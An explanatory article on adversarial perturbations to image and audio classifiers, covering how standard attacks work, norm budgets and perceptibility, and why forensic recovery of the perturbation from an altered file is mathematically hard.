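# Why small adversarial perturbations are hard to separate from the images and sounds they are added to

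## What it means to separate a perturbation from a clean image

An adversarial perturbation is a small change that an attacker computes and adds to an image or recording so that a machine-learning classifier mislabels it, while people see or hear no difference. The recipient has only the altered file. Recovering the perturbation from that file is a different problem from protecting the classifier, and researchers began studying it several years later.

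A digital image is a list of numbers. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values, three per pixel (red, green and blue). Researchers usually scale each value to between 0 and 1. Image files often store each value in 8 bits, which allows 256 levels, 1/255 apart on that scale. A sound recording is also a list of numbers, one for each instant. A classifier is a function that takes such a list and returns a score for each possible label. Its prediction is the label with the highest score.

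Write x for the clean image, δ for the perturbation and x' for the image that the analyst receives. Then

x' = x + δ,

value by value, with every entry of x' still between 0 and 1. If the clean image has 0.500 at some position and the perturbation has −0.004 there, the received image has 0.496.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why changes this small can matter to a classifier, using one that only computes a weighted sum of the pixel values. Suppose there are n values, the weights have average magnitude m, and the attacker raises each value by a small amount ε if its weight is positive and lowers it by ε if its weight is negative. The sum then grows by εmn. For 12,288 values and an ε of 1/255, that is about 48m, whereas raising one value of average weight from 0 to 1 adds only m. The paper argues that neural networks behave linearly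 enough for the same thing to happen to them. It calls the effect "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding one message inside another.

### How attacks compute the perturbation

Szegedy et al. (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name. They looked for the shortest perturbation that would produce a wrong label ℓ of their choosing. In the notation used here, the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) states their problem as

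minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to C(x + δ) = ℓ and every entry of x + δ in [0, 1],

where C is the classifier and ‖δ‖₂ is the Euclidean length of δ. For deep networks they could only approximate the solution. A later survey, *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), reproduces one of the results, a photograph of a dog that the network AlexNet labels "ostrich".

Later attacks differ mostly in how they search for a perturbation. *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples* (Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues, 2021) used PGD, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and patch attacks. FGSM and AutoAttack also appear repeatedly in work on recovery.

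- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and his co-authors, takes one step: δ = ε · sign(∇ₓJ). J is the classifier's error on the correct label, and the sign of its gradient is the direction, for each pixel value, in which the error rises. Every value moves by ε.
- PGD, projected gradient descent, repeats a smaller step of that kind many times. After each step it pulls δ back inside the budget, the largest size that the attacker allows.
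- DeepFool treats the classifier's decision boundary near the image as flat, steps towards it, and repeats until the label changes. δ is the sum of the steps.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack runs a long optimisation that trades the size of δ against the margin by which the correct label's score exceeds the best wrong one.
- AutoAttack runs an ensemble of different attacks, none of which needs hand-set parameters, and takes δ from one that succeeds.
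- An adversarial patch replaces a small area of the picture. δ is then the patch minus whatever stood there before, and zero everywhere else.

Patches fit the additive model a little awkwardly. *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples* (Nicholson and Emanuele, 2023) describes them as limited in area but not in how much they change each pixel, so a patch may be easy to see. Souri and his co-authors also limited how much each pixel inside the patch could change, so their patch is a small perturbation in the ordinary sense.

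In *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations*, Gong, Yao and colleagues (2022) write a perturbation as δ = A(x, f, ε), where A is the attack algorithm, x the clean image, f the victim classifier and ε the limit on the perturbation's size. Because δ depends on x, the same algorithm generally produces a different perturbation for each image. An analyst therefore has no fixed pattern to store and subtract, except in special cases such as a universal patch, which the attacker prepares once for use on many images.

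### One equation with two unknowns

The analyst has x' and wants to find δ. At each position, the equation x' = x + δ has one known number and two unknowns, so a 64-by-64 colour image yields 12,288 equations in 24,576 unknowns. A received value of 0.496 could be 0.500 lowered by 0.004, 0.490 raised by 0.006, or an unchanged value, and the equation fits all three equally well. Even if the analyst knows that the attacker changed each 8-bit value by at most 8/255, seventeen original values remain possible at almost every position.

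The missing information has to come from somewhere else, usually from knowledge of what photographs look like. The analyst computes a reconstruction x̂, an estimate of the clean image, and subtracts it from the received one:

δ̂ = x' − x̂.

This residual is the estimate of the perturbation. Nicholson and Emanuele get x̂ by compressing the perturbed image as a JPEG file, hypothesizing that compression tends to remove the perturbation. Souri's group and Gong's group each train a neural network to produce x̂.

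The method resembles ordinary denoising, except that the analyst wants the residual. Someone who cleans up a grainy photograph keeps x̂ and discards the residual, and small faults in x̂ hardly matter to them. Souri and colleagues describe their method as switching the roles of signal and noise. They say this is difficult because perturbations are "typically much smaller than the original signal", and they multiplied the pixel values of their printed residuals by 8 to make them visible. Gong and colleagues add that a reconstruction can remove too little, which leaves part of the perturbation in x̂, or too much, which puts genuine detail from the photograph into the residual along with the attacker's change.

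### Four tasks for one photograph

One picture in Gong's study shows a ptarmigan, a kind of grouse. The attacker wanted the picture to be classified as "shower curtain". An analyst who receives the altered picture might attempt any of four tasks, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the others.

Estimation means recovering δ itself, a list of numbers as long as the image, and it succeeds if the result is close to what the attacker added. Gong and colleagues check this in three ways. They measure the Euclidean distance between x̂ and the true clean photograph, which is also the distance between the estimated and the true perturbation. They measure prediction alignment, the share of cases in which an estimate gets the same label as the signal it stands for. Here, x̂ should be classified as "ptarmigan", and the clean photograph with δ̂ added should be classified as "shower curtain".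 They also use GradCAM, a technique that marks the regions of an image that contribute most to a given score, and compare the regions for true and estimated images. All three tests need the clean photograph, which is available in an experiment but not to an analyst handling a real attack.

Attack recognition means identifying which algorithm, and perhaps which settings, produced the altered ptarmigan. A correct answer might be "PGD, no pixel value moved by more than 4/255". Nicholson and Emanuele use 17 possible answers. Sixteen come from four attacks, each at four budgets: FGSM, two versions of PGD, and Square, which queries the classifier without using its internals. The last is a universal patch. Recognition succeeds if the answer is right for images that were not in the recogniser's training data. In *Adversarial Attack Attribution*, Dotter, Xie and colleagues (2021) set a lower standard,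 requiring only that recognition beat guessing by a statistically significant margin. They also tried to identify the network that the attacker had used to compute the perturbation.

A recogniser can do well with a rough δ̂ if the estimate preserves the attack's characteristic patterns. In principle, it could fail even with the exact δ if two algorithms produced indistinguishable perturbations. Nicholson and Emanuele raised this possibility for PGD and Square under the same budget before running their experiments.

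Detection means deciding whether an image has been attacked. A good detector flags the altered ptarmigan and lets an unaltered one through. Gong and colleagues consider this the easier problem, since a rough measure of how far an input lies from normal ones can be enough. Dotter and colleagues assume that detection is complete before recognition starts. But Souri's recogniser does both in one step, because "clean" is one of its possible answers.

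Purification means processing the attacked picture until the classifier labels it "ptarmigan" again. The processing is scored only on that label, so it gets the same score whether it removes the attacker's change or covers it with something else.

An experiment in the appendix to Gong's study shows that purification can restore an image's correct label without yielding a good estimate of the perturbation. The researchers took images that PGD had altered and ran PGD on them again, this time aiming at the correct label. To give the procedure its best chance, they assumed that the analyst knew the true label, the victim classifier and the attacker's budget. With 20 steps and a budget of 20/255, the procedure restored the correct label in 99.8% of cases. They then took the difference between the attacked and repaired images as an estimate of δ and added it to the clean image, but this reproduced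 the attacker's label in only 4.8% of cases. The second run of PGD had increased the average distance from the clean images from 20.60 to 27.53, moving the images to other points that the classifier labelled correctly. In two other settings, the procedure restored 96.2% and 82.6% of labels, while the estimated perturbation reproduced the attacker's label in 6.2% and 7.2% of cases.

Knowing δ exactly would solve purification, because subtracting it would recover x. It would also solve detection, because one would know that the image had been tampered with. The reverse is mostly untrue, since a correct label, a correct alarm or even the correct name of the algorithm is not enough to recover δ.

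### Where the question came from

For some years after 2013, the field worked mainly on making, resisting and detecting attacks. Gong and colleagues found little earlier work on recovery. The closest they could name was a 2020 method by Ren Pang and co-authors that infers an attacker's target label from their queries to a classifier.

The problem gets its current name from Reverse Engineering of Deceptions (RED), a project for which DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, requested proposals in July 2020. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics, the first phase was to produce algorithms that identify the "toolchain" behind an attack, meaning the set of programs that made it, and the second was to build large databases of such toolchains. DARPA's *RED* page describes a project that covers falsified images, video, audio and text made to deceive people, as well as perturbations.

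Research papers followed within months. Dotter and colleagues at the MITRE Corporation published their study of recognition in January 2021 and cited the DARPA effort. *Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions* (2021) appeared in March, with the agency's phrase in its title. Souri's group named their method REDRL, for reverse engineering of deceptions via residual learning. Gong's group, funded by the RED programme, then stated the recovery of δ as a problem in its own right and proposed the measures described above. Nicholson and Emanuele also had DARPA funding. The groups do not seem to have followed one another's work very closely. In January 2023, Nicholson and Emanuele still called it an open question whether adversarial examples could be classified by the attack algorithm that produced them, two years after Dotter's team had reported doing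 so. *Reverse Engineering of Deceptions on Machine- and Human-Centric Attacks* (Yao, Guo and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the area at book length, which had by then grown to include inferring details of the victim model and reverse engineering generated images.

### What a recovered perturbation is for

Gong and colleagues present recovery as a forensic diagnosis made after an attack. Its main use is attribution, or finding out who was responsible. Dotter and colleagues take the idea from computer security, where analysts trace intruders partly by their habits and their malware, and where a credible threat of being named may deter some attackers. Route Fifty's *Reverse-engineering deception-based attacks* (2020) reports DARPA's reasoning that an attacker who has slightly modified a public tool must have the skill to do so, while an attack unlike any seen before may point to a highly skilled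 group with significant resources.

This is plausible, but anyone can download FGSM and PGD from public libraries, so identifying which one was used rules out very few suspects. Dotter and colleagues treat the algorithm as one indicator alongside others, such as intent and infrastructure. They also cite Guitton and Korzak, who argued in 2013 that the sophistication of a cyber-attack does not necessarily show who carried it out.

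The remaining use is to learn what the attacker was trying to do. An analyst who can run the victim classifier on the altered ptarmigan image can learn part of this without recovering anything, because the classifier will output "shower curtain". A good estimate adds the true label and the part of the picture that the attack worked on, which Gong and colleagues call the adversary saliency region. They need the victim classifier or a reasonable substitute to find this region. In practice, the analyst may not know which classifier the attacker was targeting, and *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?* (2023) describes an attempt to work that out from the altered images.

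## How norm limits keep a perturbation small

An attacker who could change an image freely would just replace it with another one. A budget rules this out, and researchers nearly always state the budget as a limit on a norm, which turns a whole list of changes into a single number. Four norms are in common use. For a perturbation with entries δ₁ to δₙ:

- L0 is the number of entries that differ from zero.
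- L1 is the sum of the absolute values, |δ₁| + … + |δₙ|.
- L2 is the Euclidean length, the square root of δ₁² + … + δₙ².
- L-infinity is the largest absolute value among the entries.

The L1 and L2 norms of a perturbation δ are (|δ₁|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p) with p = 1 and p = 2, and L-infinity is the limit as p grows. Researchers also call L0 a norm, but strictly it isn't one, because doubling a perturbation leaves its number of nonzero entries unchanged.

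The three perturbations below have the same L1 size. Each changes a picture of four grey pixels with values 0.50, 0.30, 0.80 and 0.60.

| Perturbation | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.40, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| (0.20, −0.20, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| (0.10, −0.10, 0.10, −0.10) | 4 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

An L0 budget of 1 allows only the top row, where one pixel goes from mid-grey to nearly white. An L-infinity budget of 0.10 allows only the bottom row, where every pixel changes a little. An L2 budget of 0.30 allows the bottom two rows. L0 alone doesn't limit how much a chosen pixel changes, so some attackers add an L-infinity limit.

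### The budgets in a real photograph

Many classifiers take colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, which have 150,528 values. If no value may change by more than ε, the L2 length of the perturbation is at most ε√150,528, or about 388ε, which it reaches when every value changes by exactly ε. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures how closely the changed image matches the original, on a logarithmic scale in decibels (dB). A higher PSNR means a closer match, and making the change ten times smaller adds 20 dB. PSNR is −10 log₁₀ of the mean squared error, which is at most ε², so PSNR is at least −20 log₁₀ ε.

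The last column of the next table compares the energies of the image and the perturbation, where energy is the sum of squared values. It assumes that the image has a root-mean-square value of 0.5 and that the perturbation changes every value by the maximum the limit allows.

| L-infinity budget | L2 length, at most | PSNR, at least | Energy relative to the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 1.5 | 48.1 dB | 0.006% |
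| 4/255 | 6.1 | 36.1 dB | 0.1% |
| 8/255 | 12.2 | 30.1 dB | 0.4% |
| 16/255 | 24.3 | 24.0 dB | 1.6% |

FGSM, the one-step attack, comes close to these limits and falls short only where a pixel is already near black or white. Attacks that use less than the full budget at some pixels have smaller L2 lengths and higher PSNRs. The PSNR column also shows how accurate a reconstruction of the clean image must be to recover the perturbation, since a reconstruction with a PSNR of 30 dB contains errors as large as a full 8/255 perturbation.

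The smallest budget in the table can be justified by how computers store images. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that there is no good reason for a classifier's answer to change when every entry of a perturbation is smaller than 1/255, the precision of an 8-bit image. This argument does not cover 8/255, which is eight grey levels, although *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025) describes it as the typical budget for testing.

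An L2 limit is harder to picture because its meaning depends on the size of the image. In an image with 150,528 values, a limit of 3 allows every value to change by 3/388 = 0.0077, or about two grey levels. In a 32-by-32 colour image, which has 3,072 values, the same limit allows a change of about 14 grey levels per value. The attacker can also concentrate the change in a few pixels. Turning three black pixels white changes nine values by 1 each, which gives an L2 length of √9 = 3. In the larger image, this perturbation and the even one have the same L2 length and therefore the same PSNR, 42.2 dB.

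Successful attacks can use less than this. *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity* (2022) reports an attack that fooled a classifier on 98% of images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Its perturbations had an L2 length of 1.81, which is an average change of 1.2 grey levels per value in a 224-by-224 image.

An L1 limit forces a perturbation to be somewhat concentrated. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) uses a limit of 20 for ImageNet. Spread evenly over an image's 150,528 values, this is 0.03 of a grey level each, which an 8-bit file cannot store. An attacker who saves the image in that format can change at most 5,100 values, or 3.4% of them, by one grey level each.

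### Why such a small change moves a classifier

Against the weighted-sum classifier described earlier, whose score is w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, the attacker moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. Entry i then contributes ε|wᵢ|, the most it can, and the score shifts by

ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|).

If the four-pixel picture has weights 2, −1, 0.5 and −0.5, an L-infinity budget of 0.10 can shift the score by up to 0.40, because the absolute values of the weights add up to 4. The bottom row of the first table shows the perturbation that does this. With an L1 budget of 0.40, the attacker can shift the score by up to 0.80 by changing only the pixel with the largest weight, as in the top row. Under an L2 budget, the best perturbation is proportional to the weights and shifts the score by the budget times the Euclidean length of w.

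Each extra pixel adds a term to the sum without raising ε. With an average weight of size m and ε = 8/255, the shift is 385m for a 64-by-64 colour image and 4,722m for a 224-by-224 one. A classifier for larger images could have smaller weights. If m shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the score's response to random noise stays constant, but the worst-case shift still grows in proportion to √n.

Random noise of the same size shifts the weighted sum much less because its contributions mostly cancel. If each value of the 224-by-224 image moves up or down by 8/255 at random and every weight has size m, the typical shift is about 12m, smaller than the attacker's by a factor of 388. Goodfellow's group also found a difference when training networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A network trained on FGSM images misclassified 17.9% of such images, while training with random noise of the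 same maximum size instead gave an error rate of 86.2% on FGSM images.

The formula is exact for a linear classifier. The same group tested one that told 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% with a perturbation limit of 0.25. That is 64 grey levels, a plainly visible change, but the digits are almost pure black and white and people can still read them.

Deep networks are not linear, so their sensitivity has to be measured. Redgrave and Czajka ran AutoAttack on ResNet50, an image network they had trained in the ordinary way to identify 200 bird species from 224-by-224 photographs. At a budget of one grey level, its accuracy fell from 73.72% to 0.15%. At the same budget, the accuracy of a smaller network for CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 images in ten categories, fell from 91.67% to 39.15%. The linear argument predicts a difference in this direction, but image size is not the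 only cause, because the same kind of network fell from 70.90% to 14.42% on CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size in 100 categories.

Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in medical imaging in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*. Their network rates how confidently an observer would see faint inserts in CT scans of a plastic test object. FGSM made it give the wrong rating in up to 75% of cases, with changes they describe as visually imperceptible.

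### What theory proves about the distance needed

In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) make the argument mathematically for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole image. Their networks have random weights and sort inputs into two classes by the sign of the output. For an input x with d values, they prove that a perturbation of L2 length on the order of ‖x‖₂/√d is usually enough to flip the sign, and that a single step along the gradient finds it with probability at least 0.95.

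The proof combines three facts, each of which holds with high probability:

- The output is no larger than some constant a.
- The gradient at x, which gives the direction of fastest change, has length at least C.
- Within a distance of 2a/C from x, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

Moving that distance against a positive output, always along the gradient, lowers it by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3. Since 4a/3 is more than a, the output crosses zero. The third fact is the precise sense in which the network is nearly linear around x. (Showing that one straight step also works takes a longer argument.)

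For an image with a root-mean-square value of 0.5, ‖x‖₂/√d is 0.5 regardless of the number of pixels. A perturbation of length 0.5, spread evenly over 150,528 values, changes each by about a third of a grey level. This estimate gives only the order of magnitude, because the theorem leaves out a constant that depends on the network's design. Daniely and Mehalel note that even a random linear classifier needs a perturbation of about this length, so the order of magnitude can hardly be improved.

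*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ2 Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) had reached the same order for fully connected networks, in which each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. It attributes the vulnerability to the network, whereas some earlier theories attributed it to the distribution of the data. If the data were the cause, every classifier for the task would be vulnerable, yet people seem to perform the same tasks without being fooled.

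The 2026 result applies only to networks with a fixed number of layers and restricted widths, and it excludes ReLU, a very common activation function with a sharp corner at zero. More importantly, it concerns networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, and training can make a network more or less vulnerable. One of Redgrave and Czajka's CIFAR-10 networks, trained on attacked images, classified 45.52% of images correctly under AutoAttack at 8/255, while its ordinarily trained counterpart got none right.

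### A small norm is not the same as an invisible change

"Imperceptible" can mean that a person still names the same object, or that a person cannot tell the picture was altered. Balli and colleagues use the first meaning in their formula, which requires a person to give the same answer before and after the change, so a perturbation can satisfy it and still be visible as grain.

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, found that norm limits do not guarantee that people will still label an image correctly. They showed 399 people unaltered images, ordinary adversarial images, or images with perturbations of the same norm, designed to mislead people as well as the network, and asked them to choose one of ten labels.

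| Norm and size of change | Unaltered | Ordinary attack | Designed to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, 4 to 5% of pixels on average (digits) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, 6 (32-by-32 photographs) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity, 0.1 (32-by-32 photographs) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The percentages are the share of correct answers. The 3% arises because a few well-placed strokes can turn one digit into another. The L2 and L-infinity limits were large, however. An L2 length of 6 spread evenly over 3,072 values changes each by about 28 grey levels, and an L-infinity limit of 0.1 allows changes of 25.5 grey levels, about three times the usual 8/255. Sharif and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to fool people at lower limits, and they do not claim that the perturbations in published adversarial images were visible.

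Norms also fail when a change with a very large norm leaves a picture looking almost the same. Sharif's paper reproduces two 32-by-32 images that other researchers had shifted and rotated slightly. Each looks much like its original, but the L2 distance between them is at least 15.83, and at least one pixel value has changed by 0.87 or more of the full range.

In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tested whether people can tell that a picture has changed at all. Participants pressed a key to strengthen a perturbation step by step and stopped when they first saw a difference. They could return to the original at any time, which made the test more sensitive than casual viewing. The researchers analysed 42 people's responses to photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat.

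Two perturbations that change the same number of values by the same amount have equal Lp norms for every p, so one comparison was enough to reject every value of p at once. In the cat photograph, one perturbation changed 288 red values scattered at random, and another changed 288 red values around the eyes. The median participant noticed the scattered change at 62 grey levels and the change around the eyes at 37. Colour had a similar effect. In the panda image, people noticed a change to the red, green and blue values of 96 pixels at 31 levels, but noticed a change to 288 red values only at 57.5.

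Sen's group also found that changing more of a picture can make the change harder to see. When they moved the values in a central square of the panda picture towards mid-grey, the median participant noticed at 6 levels, compared with 9.5 when they did the same to the whole picture. They suspect that the edge of the square stood out against the black and white fur. Of the pixel norms, p = 3 fitted the participants' answers best, though still poorly, and attackers rarely use it.

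Busy detail hides small changes near it, an effect that vision scientists call masking, while a flat area such as a clear sky exposes them. *VIP* (2025) describes an attack that produced better-looking images with no fixed limit than with an L-infinity limit of 0.2, apparently because a uniform limit allows the same change in flat regions as in detailed ones. Attackers can also exploit colour vision. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* reports work that replaced the norm with CIEDE2000, a measure of how different two colours look, and found that larger perturbations could then stay hidden. On that scale, according to *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020), people generally cannot see a difference below 1 and see one at a glance from about 2.

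### How visible is 8/255?

Studies differ widely on how large a change people notice. When Redgrave and Czajka asked 330 people whether bird photographs had been altered, participants mostly missed changes of one grey level but caught a majority at 4/255 and more than 80% at 8/255. They had practised on examples and saw each bird in several versions, which must have helped. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), volunteers picked out the altered face photograph 60.8% of the time at 8/255 and 35% at 4/255, which the paper treats as chance performance.

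*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports that people flagged only 27.4% of altered images at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255. The paper also compares four attacks at 16/255, where participants flagged between about 30% and 84% of the images, depending on the attack. Each participant had to choose the 20 most altered-looking pictures from 40 that were all adversarial, so the average had to be 50% and the percentages show only which attacks are more visible than others. Still, the spread shows how much a perturbation's visibility depends on its pattern when its largest entry is fixed.

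Whether people notice a perturbation also depends on viewing conditions. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), six election security experts looked at physical adversarial examples and accepted 16/255 as imperceptible by majority vote. Most of Redgrave and Czajka's participants noticed something on a screen at half that budget.

Researchers increasingly report LPIPS, which measures how different two images are by comparing a trained neural network's internal responses to them. It is 0 for identical images. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), one version of LPIPS correlated closely with how often people spotted attacks of several kinds (r = 0.94). Sen's group had rejected a distance based on another network's responses, but they required the distance to be the same whenever people first noticed a change, which is a stricter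 test than correlation.

LPIPS helps compare the effect of a perturbation budget with that of ordinary image edits. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), perturbations at 8/255 had an average LPIPS of 0.067. Saving the same images as high-quality JPEG files gave 0.006, and trimming two pixels and resizing gave 0.074. The paper does not claim that the perturbations are invisible and notes that some of the changes can be seen on close inspection. *RAID* (2025), a set of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, has averages of 0.09 at 8/255 and 0.24 at 16/255. *RAID* also avoids calling the perturbations imperceptible, since a low LPIPS does not measure what people see.

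### The same limits for sound

Joshi, Kataria and colleagues (2022), in *AdvEst*, write an attack on a speaker-identification system in the same additive form, with the same kinds of norm limit. They call the results "(almost) inaudible". For sound, the natural measure of size is the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels,

20 log₁₀(‖x‖₂/‖δ‖₂),

which compares the perturbation with the recording itself, whereas PSNR compares it with the largest possible value. An 8/255 perturbation of the photograph in the table above has a PSNR of 30.1 dB but a signal-to-noise ratio of 24 dB.

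Suppose a recording's samples range from −1 to 1 and the speech in it has a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.1. A perturbation that changes every sample by 0.001 is 40 dB below the speech and has 0.01% of its energy. The usual 16-bit sound format has steps of 1/32,768, so a perturbation of one step would be 70 dB below the speech. A change of one grey level in the photograph is only 42 dB below the picture, so an attacker can make much finer changes to sound. Ten seconds of sound at 16,000 samples per second also gives the attacker 160,000 values to change, slightly more than the photograph has.

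Under the same L-infinity limit, a perturbation can be more audible in some recordings than in others. A perturbation with an amplitude of 0.001 is 40 dB below a voice with an amplitude of 0.1, but only 20 dB below a voice with an amplitude of 0.01. During a pause where the background has an amplitude of 0.0005, the perturbation is about 6 dB louder than the background.

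## Why a small error in the cleaned image spoils the estimate

An analyst who subtracts a reconstruction x̂ from the received image x' gets the estimate δ̂ = x' − x̂. The true perturbation is x' − x, so the error of the estimate is

δ̂ − δ = (x' − x̂) − (x' − x) = −(x̂ − x).

The estimated perturbation is the received image minus the reconstruction x̂, so any error in the reconstruction appears in the estimate with its sign reversed. This holds at every pixel, for any attack and any way of computing x̂. Suppose an attack changes a pixel from 0.500 to 0.496, and the analyst reconstructs the clean value as 0.503. The reconstruction is 0.003 too high, so the estimated perturbation is 0.003 too low, at −0.007 instead of −0.004. An error of 0.003 is only 0.6% of the clean pixel value, but it is 75% of the perturbation.

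The same happens over a whole photograph. If the photograph has a root-mean-square (RMS) value of 0.5 and its reconstruction has an RMS error of 4/255, the error's Euclidean length is about 3% of the photograph's. But that is half the length of a perturbation that changes every value by 8/255, and twice the length of one that changes every value by 2/255.

### Doing nothing as a baseline

If the analyst returns x' unchanged as the reconstruction, the residual is zero everywhere, and its error as an estimate of δ is ‖δ‖₂, the length of the perturbation. A useful method must have a smaller error than this, which is harder to achieve when the attacker's budget is small because x' is already very close to x. For example, if every value is changed by 2/255, x' has a PSNR of 42.1 dB, so a reconstruction at 40 dB gives a worse estimate of δ than returning x' unchanged.

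Gong and colleagues tried to repair attacked images by running PGD a second time. All three settings they tested gave a larger average error (22.67 to 27.63) than estimating the perturbation as zero would have (20.60). CDD-RED, the network they trained for this task, had an average error of 11.73.

The paper doesn't report the zero estimate's error for its CIFAR-10 test. That error equals the length of the perturbation, which is at most 1.74 for a 32-by-32 colour image when no value changes by more than 8/255. Denoised smoothing, a method built to clean images for a classifier, had an average error of 4.50, more than two and a half times that maximum, yet the classifier labelled 71.75% of the reconstructions correctly. CDD-RED's error was 1.52, only slightly below the maximum, so it may not have been much better than the zero estimate, if at all.

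The zero estimate fails completely on prediction alignment. If the attack worked, adding nothing to the clean photograph never reproduces the attacker's label, and leaving the adversarial image x' unchanged never restores the clean label. A method therefore needs to do well on both measures.

### What a 36 dB reconstruction gives

An RMS error of 4/255 corresponds to a PSNR of 36.1 dB, and a reconstruction that accurate would look excellent beside the original. How well the residual matches δ depends on the budget. One way to measure the match is the cosine of the angle between them,

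cos = (δ̂ · δ) / (‖δ̂‖₂‖δ‖₂),

where δ̂ · δ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The cosine is 1 if the residual is an exact copy of δ at any strength, 0 if the two are unrelated, and −1 if the residual is δ with its sign reversed.

Write e = x̂ − x for the reconstruction's error, so that δ̂ = δ − e, and assume for now that e is uncorrelated with δ, meaning e · δ = 0. Then δ̂ · δ = ‖δ‖₂² and ‖δ̂‖₂² = ‖δ‖₂² + ‖e‖₂², which gives

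cos = 1/√(1 + r²), with r = ‖e‖₂/‖δ‖₂.

The table gives r for perturbations that change every value by the full budget. Where r is above 1, the estimate is less accurate than the zero estimate.

| Perturbation | r at 36.1 dB | Cosine at 36.1 dB | PSNR needed for a cosine of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 0.25 | 0.97 | 30.3 dB |
| 8/255 | 0.5 | 0.89 | 36.4 dB |
| 4/255 | 1 | 0.71 | 42.4 dB |
| 2/255 | 2 | 0.45 | 48.4 dB |
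| 1/255 | 4 | 0.24 | 54.4 dB |

A residual whose cosine with δ is 0.45 still contains a good deal of information about δ. Two unrelated random lists of 150,528 values typically have a cosine of magnitude about 0.003. If the reconstruction's errors follow a bell curve, the residual has the right sign at 69% of the values for a 2/255 perturbation, compared with 98% at 8/255. An analyst who knew r could improve the estimate by shrinking it. Multiplying the 2/255 residual by 0.2 cuts its error from twice the length of δ to 0.89 times that length, slightly less than the error from assuming there is no perturbation. Such an estimate may be good enough to identify the attack, but subtracting it from x' would remove very little of the perturbation.

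### When the error is correlated with the perturbation

If we drop the assumption that e · δ = 0, an error of a given length can point in any direction. For an 8/255 perturbation, an error half as long as δ can turn the estimate at most 30 degrees away from δ, so the cosine between the two is at least 0.87. For a 2/255 perturbation, the error is longer than δ, and the cosine can be anything from −1 to 1.

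The likeliest way for the assumption to fail is that the reconstruction keeps a share k of the perturbation:

x̂ = x + kδ + u, and so δ̂ = (1 − k)δ − u,

where u is the rest of the error and is uncorrelated with δ. Suppose first that the perturbation is 8/255 and the reconstruction is perfect except that it keeps half of δ. Its PSNR is 36.1 dB, and the residual is an exact half-strength copy of δ, with a cosine of 1. Now suppose that the perturbation is 2/255, and the reconstruction keeps all of it and also loses photographic detail with an RMS value of 3.46/255. The PSNR is again 36.1 dB, since 2² + 3.46² is about 4². But the residual now consists entirely of photographic detail, and its cosine with δ is 0.

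Even the reconstruction with the smallest expected squared error keeps some of δ. By a standard result in estimation theory, its error e is uncorrelated with anything computed from x', including the residual δ̂. Since δ = δ̂ + e, e · δ equals ‖e‖₂² on average, so the reconstruction keeps a share k = r² of the perturbation. With r = 0.5 it keeps a quarter, and the cosine between the residual and δ is √(1 − r²) = 0.87, the lowest value possible for an error of that length. Training a network to minimise squared error therefore pushes it towards leaving some of the perturbation in place.

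### Under-denoising and over-denoising

A reconstruction can remove too little from the received image, which Gong and colleagues call under-denoising, or too much, which they call over-denoising. Reducing one of these errors tends to increase the other, as a simple filter shows.

Suppose one component of a photograph, such as a pattern of fine stripes, has strength s. The perturbation adds d to the same component, so the analyst receives s + d. The filter multiplies this by a factor w between 0 and 1, leaving w(s + d) in the reconstruction and (1 − w)(s + d) in the residual. A w close to 1 leaves most of d in the reconstruction, while a small w moves most of s into the residual. In either case, the residual contains s and d in the same proportions as the received image.

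Let S and N be the average squares of s and d, and suppose the two are uncorrelated. The filter's expected squared error is

(1 − w)²S + w²N,

which is smallest at w = S/(S + N), where it equals SN/(S + N). In grass or fur, the detail might be three times as strong as the perturbation, so that S = 9N. The best w is then 0.9 and the error is 0.9N, when doing nothing gives N. In a clear sky, with the proportions reversed, the best w is 0.1 and the error falls to 0.1N. The residual is nearly all photograph in the grass and nearly all perturbation in the sky. Real denoisers do better than this filter because they use the surrounding picture to predict s, but they too have most trouble where the detail is strong and hard to predict.

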